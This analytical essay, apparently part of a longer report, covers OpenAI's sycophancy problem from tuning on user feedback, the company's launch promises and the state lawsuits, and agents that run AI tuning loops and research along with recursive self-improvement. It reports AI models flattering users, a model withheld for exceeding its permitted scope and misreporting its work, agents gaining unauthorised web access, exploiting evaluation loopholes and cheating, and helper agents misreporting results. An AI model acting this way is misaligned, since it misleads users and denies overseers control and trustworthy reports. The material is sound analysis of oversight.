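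A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 looked at advice on personal dilemmas. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. This figure is relative, so if humans sided with the person in 40% of cases, for example, the models would do so in about 60%. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right.

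This explains how an A/B test can favour a model that gives worse advice. Someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend can click thumbs-up on an answer that takes their side, but the test doesn't collect the friend's opinion. The person asking may also be a poor judge of the answer, because it made them surer of themselves. The study concerned personal dilemmas, and people may like flattery less when they ask for working code.

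How often people return to a chatbot is also an ambiguous sign of whether it is good for them. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study with 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. But the finding should have made OpenAI cautious about treating daily use as evidence that a new version was good for people.

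People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals had improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected in LMArena's popular vote. Training on users' preferences also brought what one of them called a "wow" increase in daily active users. Some of that popularity may reflect real improvements, such as clearer writing, that tests of science and reasoning don't measure. OpenAI could not use votes or usage to distinguish these improvements from flattery, because flattery also increases votes and usage.

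### Promises and the "user signals" memo

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look ...". It also said it would include sycophancy evaluations in the launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates.

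In its first account of the update, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery after a few weeks, but not if they stay satisfied because the chatbot keeps agreeing with them.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI said the new model reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends. Many users disliked its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, OpenAI released an update developed with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

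That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo quoted in the article that Low reposted, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of rankings such as LMArena. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer without being overly agreeable. OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from having too much influence.

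The memo is consistent with the May promise, because a company can train on user feedback and still refuse to release a model that turns out badly. But more training on such feedback makes it more likely that a candidate model will be sycophantic and still get excellent user ratings, and someone then has to be willing to block its release.

The article also reports that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay that month's release of GPT-5.2 to have more time to improve the model. The promise may not have covered that kind of objection.

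Later tests by outsiders are mildly reassuring. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. The second result is more relevant to the memo, because GPT-5.2 came out so soon after the memo that its training is unlikely to have been affected.

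### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to protect children and other vulnerable users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage trust, and that it can therefore reinforce dangerous beliefs. In a press release quoted by RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT for compulsive use by minors, partly through "a trained tendency toward agreement".

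The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No court has established any of the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

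OpenAI has already acknowledged facts that support part of this case. Its training rewarded answers that users liked, and it released a sycophantic model because users approved of it. These facts are not evidence for the much stronger claim that OpenAI set out to make children use ChatGPT compulsively. If the suits reach trial, they could make internal launch documents public, as the cases against Meta did.

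### An update that lowered the scores

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for people who use ChatGPT without paying, without logging in or on the cheaper Go plan. It wanted shorter answers and less flattery. Infobae gives the results that OpenAI published for this version and the one from three weeks earlier:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
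| HealthBench (health questions, adjusted for length) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of health answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The drop in the MentalHealthBench score is probably not due to chance. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97, and if the old score's was similar, the difference is a little over two standard errors.

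In April 2025, OpenAI had let good scores outweigh doubts about the model's behaviour. This time it accepted lower scores at least partly to change the model's behaviour, though shorter answers are also cheaper to produce. The AI news site Mixed, cited by Infobae, noted that OpenAI's release note contained no comparative results on flattery, so outsiders can see how much accuracy fell but not how much less the model flatters people. Since OpenAI has made sycophancy part of its launch review, it should be able to publish that figure.

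### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI clearly now tests more kinds of behaviour. Its safety report on the 7 October versions, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists evaluations of mental-health conversations with simulated users and of deceptive interactions with users. However, the report is not evidence that a bad result would stop a release.

The best evidence of a release blocked over behaviour is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its permitted scope and in how it told users about the work it had done, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. These are behavioural failures of the kind the promise covers. But the decision followed several security incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to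 outside websites, so the company had strong reasons to be careful regardless of the promise.

A test of the promise would be an update that users liked in an A/B test but testers disliked for reasons nobody could quantify. OpenAI has not publicly described withholding such an update, but it may have done so, since the public does not normally learn about blocked updates. OpenAI could show this by publishing how many candidate updates won their A/B tests but failed behaviour review.

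## AI agents that run the tuning loop

For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers designed the candidate versions and metrics ranked them. In some newer systems, an AI agent designs the candidates too. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next.

A fixed search method can only pick from options that someone has listed. A grid search over learning rates and batch sizes can't add a layer to the model or change how it reads its data. An agent that can edit the training program can try almost anything a programmer could write. A metric still determines which edits stay, but nobody can review the options beforehand. More therefore depends on whether the metric is right and on which files the agent can't change.

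### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's agent for improving computer programs. It works in a cycle:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. Software takes some earlier programs from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
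3. A language model suggests a change to one of them.
4. The evaluator scores the changed program, usually on easy tests first, so that bad programs cost little.
5. The software stores the new program with its scores and goes back to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of programs so that the search is less likely to get stuck on one that scored well early. A problem typically takes thousands of suggestions. Results were worse when the team switched off the cycle and always started from the original program.

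In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps. It made 15 successive changes to a program that searched for such methods, rewriting its optimiser, starting values, loss function and hyperparameter ranges. The final program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the loss function, but not the evaluator that counted the multiplications. The evaluator also rounded every number to a whole or half number, so an approximate answer couldn't succeed.

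Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems, with these results:

| Target | Reported gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Recent workloads that the search had not used, then measurements after rollout |
| A kernel (a small, heavily used program) for training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Half of the input sizes kept out of the search |
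| A kernel for attention | 32% faster | Random inputs during the search, then review by experts |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Unnecessary bits removed | Review by the chip's designers |

These are the company's own figures. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the Gemini kernel used to take engineers several months and now takes days, but Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement gives the earlier time as weeks.

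The second row also shows how limited such gains can be. Running the kernel 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by about 19%. For that to shorten training by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even eliminating its running time entirely would shorten training by only about 5%.

Delegation was fairly safe here because speed was almost the only goal. AlphaEvolve could change how the kernel divided up a multiplication, but not the answer. Similarly, the data-centre program only ranked machines that other software had already identified as able to run the job.

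Most goals are harder to write down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. People therefore spend some of the time the agent saves working on the evaluator.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, published autoresearch in March 2026. It applies the same idea to training a small language model on a single processor. A person writes instructions in a text file, and an agent then repeats these steps:

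1. Edit the training script, which contains the model's design, its optimiser and its hyperparameters.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Measure its loss on held-out text.
4. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise undo it.

The loss is in bits per byte, which is validation loss calculated with base-2 logarithms and averaged over the bytes of the text instead of the tokens. Averaging over bytes makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers.

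The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour. Mentat's *autoresearch*, a short profile of the project, describes a run of about two days in which the agent made hundreds of edits and kept about twenty. The kept edits included small changes to the model's design and a corrected optimiser setting, and the result beat a record that Karpathy had set by tuning by hand.

Some of those twenty edits may have been lucky. At twelve an hour, two days allow 576 experiments. Suppose none of the edits had any effect and the scores differed only by random noise. The agent would still keep an edit whenever its score was the best so far. In a series of equally good scores, the nth has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so counting the original script as the first, the expected number of kept edits is

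1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/577 ≈ 5.9

A real run could have fewer than six lucky edits, because many edits make the model worse. It could also have more, because each real improvement sets a new baseline that a lucky edit can then beat. Twenty is well above six, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. Running each of the twenty winners three more times with different random seeds would take five hours and identify many of the lucky ones.

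Improvements found this way may not carry over to other settings. adlrocha's blog post *Auto-research* points out that the time limit makes the agent optimise for one particular processor, so by design the results don't transfer across machines. A faster processor gets through more text in five minutes, so a different edit might work best on it. The earlier experiments with small proxies give reasons for both hope and caution about whether the improvements transfer to larger models. A developer would have to retest the kept edits at the larger size, ideally all together.

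Karpathy's rules forbid the agent from changing the file that loads the data and calculates the score, which rules out the simplest way to cheat. Other loopholes may remain. For example, the five-minute limit excludes start-up time, so an edit that moved work into the start-up phase might gain computing time that isn't counted. Composer's use of a leftover cache file and the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a capable agent will sometimes find such loopholes.

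### What the laboratories say about themselves

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch are single projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have published broader figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of them:

| Company | Figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimate that Claude makes them about four times as productive | People may misjudge their own speed |
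| Anthropic | Engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024 | More code need not mean more progress |
| Anthropic | Claude beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | Good single decisions may not add up to a good project |
| OpenAI | The share of research computing spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months | It measures spending, not results |

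In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

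OpenAI's figure is the more convincing one because it is less flattering to the company. It also shows why success rates alone are a poor measure of autonomy. A task counts as a success even if a researcher corrected the agent halfway through, so success doesn't show that the agent could have finished alone.

### Research without a score

Outside researchers tested what agents do without a metric for their progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, extra processors for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers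 who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the team's eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and wrote up the failures. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

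The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which gave them something like a metric. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

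Another attempt at self-improvement also went badly. After some pilot runs, the team asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' instructions and tools. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on one of the two questions, showed the same weaknesses, except that it spent its budget in just over two days instead of leaving it unused.

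Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. However, the published reviews describe basic faults, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts. A grader with different views would probably have noticed these faults too.

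### Is this self-improvement?

Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026) finds in a research note that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into making better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human involvement.

AlphaEvolve meets the first definition because it sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's suggestions. It doesn't meet the last because people chose the problems and wrote the evaluators. Autoresearch doesn't clearly meet even the first. The agent that edits the script runs on a different model from the small one it improves, so improving the small model doesn't improve the agent. That would change if a developer used the edits to train the agent's successor.

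People disagree about what these systems could become. Some think they do ordinary engineering, because engineers have used software to tune software for decades, people still set the target, and a 1% saving is welcome but not alarming. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a related argument in his essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects models to become central to their own development, but he also expects friction and repetition to increase as developers add more agents and computing power, so that progress looks more linear than exponential.

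The opposing view is that this loop already has the form of self-improvement, because a system proposes changes to the process that produces systems like itself, tests them and keeps what works. On this view, the gains are small only because the search space is narrow, and developers are widening it.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues counts against that last claim. Their agents had about as wide a search space as possible, with their own computers, outside processors and the whole web. But they lacked the judgment to tell a promising failure from a dead end, and no automatic score supplied it. A wider search space helps most where a reliable metric already exists, such as kernel speed.

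The ordinary-engineering view also has a weakness. People limit what a system optimises for when they set its target, but this doesn't stop the gains from feeding back into later models. If each saving in training produces a model that finds a larger saving, progress will accelerate even if a person chooses every target.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same. In their simplest calibrated model, this happens if

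a × b × c > 1

- a is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually brings. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing a given level of ability requires.
- b is how much one more point of AI capability raises research effort.
- c is how many points of capability come from better algorithms.

By these estimates, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has grown about in proportion to research effort (a ≈ 1). Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (c ≈ 6.5). Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each additional point led to more than about 15% more research (b > 1/6.5).

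The estimate of the actual gain per point starts from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model released that month. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude now makes them four times as productive, each point added about 9% to their productivity, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At 15% per point, they would be roughly ten times as productive.

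AlphaEvolve's saving shows what the difference means. Suppose Google used the 1% of training time that it saved for more training:

1. The extra training adds about 0.065 points of capability.
2. At 9% per point, research becomes about 0.6% more productive.
3. This eventually makes the algorithms about 0.6% more efficient, which adds another 0.04 points, and so on.

Each round is about 0.6 times as large as the one before, so the original 1% grows to about 2.4% and stops. Above the 15% threshold, each round would be larger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition from a different model. It adds that a more productive laboratory can progress faster without crossing the threshold, so rapid progress alone does not show that the feedback has become self-sustaining.

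The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and research also depends on computing for experiments, not just people's work. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, but doesn't use it in the calculation. If it did, with research effort still tripling, *a* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. The feedback also seems to be getting stronger, because recent improvements in AI have helped researchers much more than early ones did. It is therefore reasonable but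 not certain to conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, and two of the paper's authors write in the METR note that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even above the threshold, growth might soon slow again, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. It happens when AI speeds up only some parts of the work and the others become the bottleneck, as with the kernel that took up 5% of training. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress could become very fast on anything with a good automatic score and stay slow elsewhere.

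The time each round takes matters too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. A round of autoresearch takes five minutes, but it leaves the agent unchanged. Making a better agent usually means training a new model, which took weeks even for Olmo 3.
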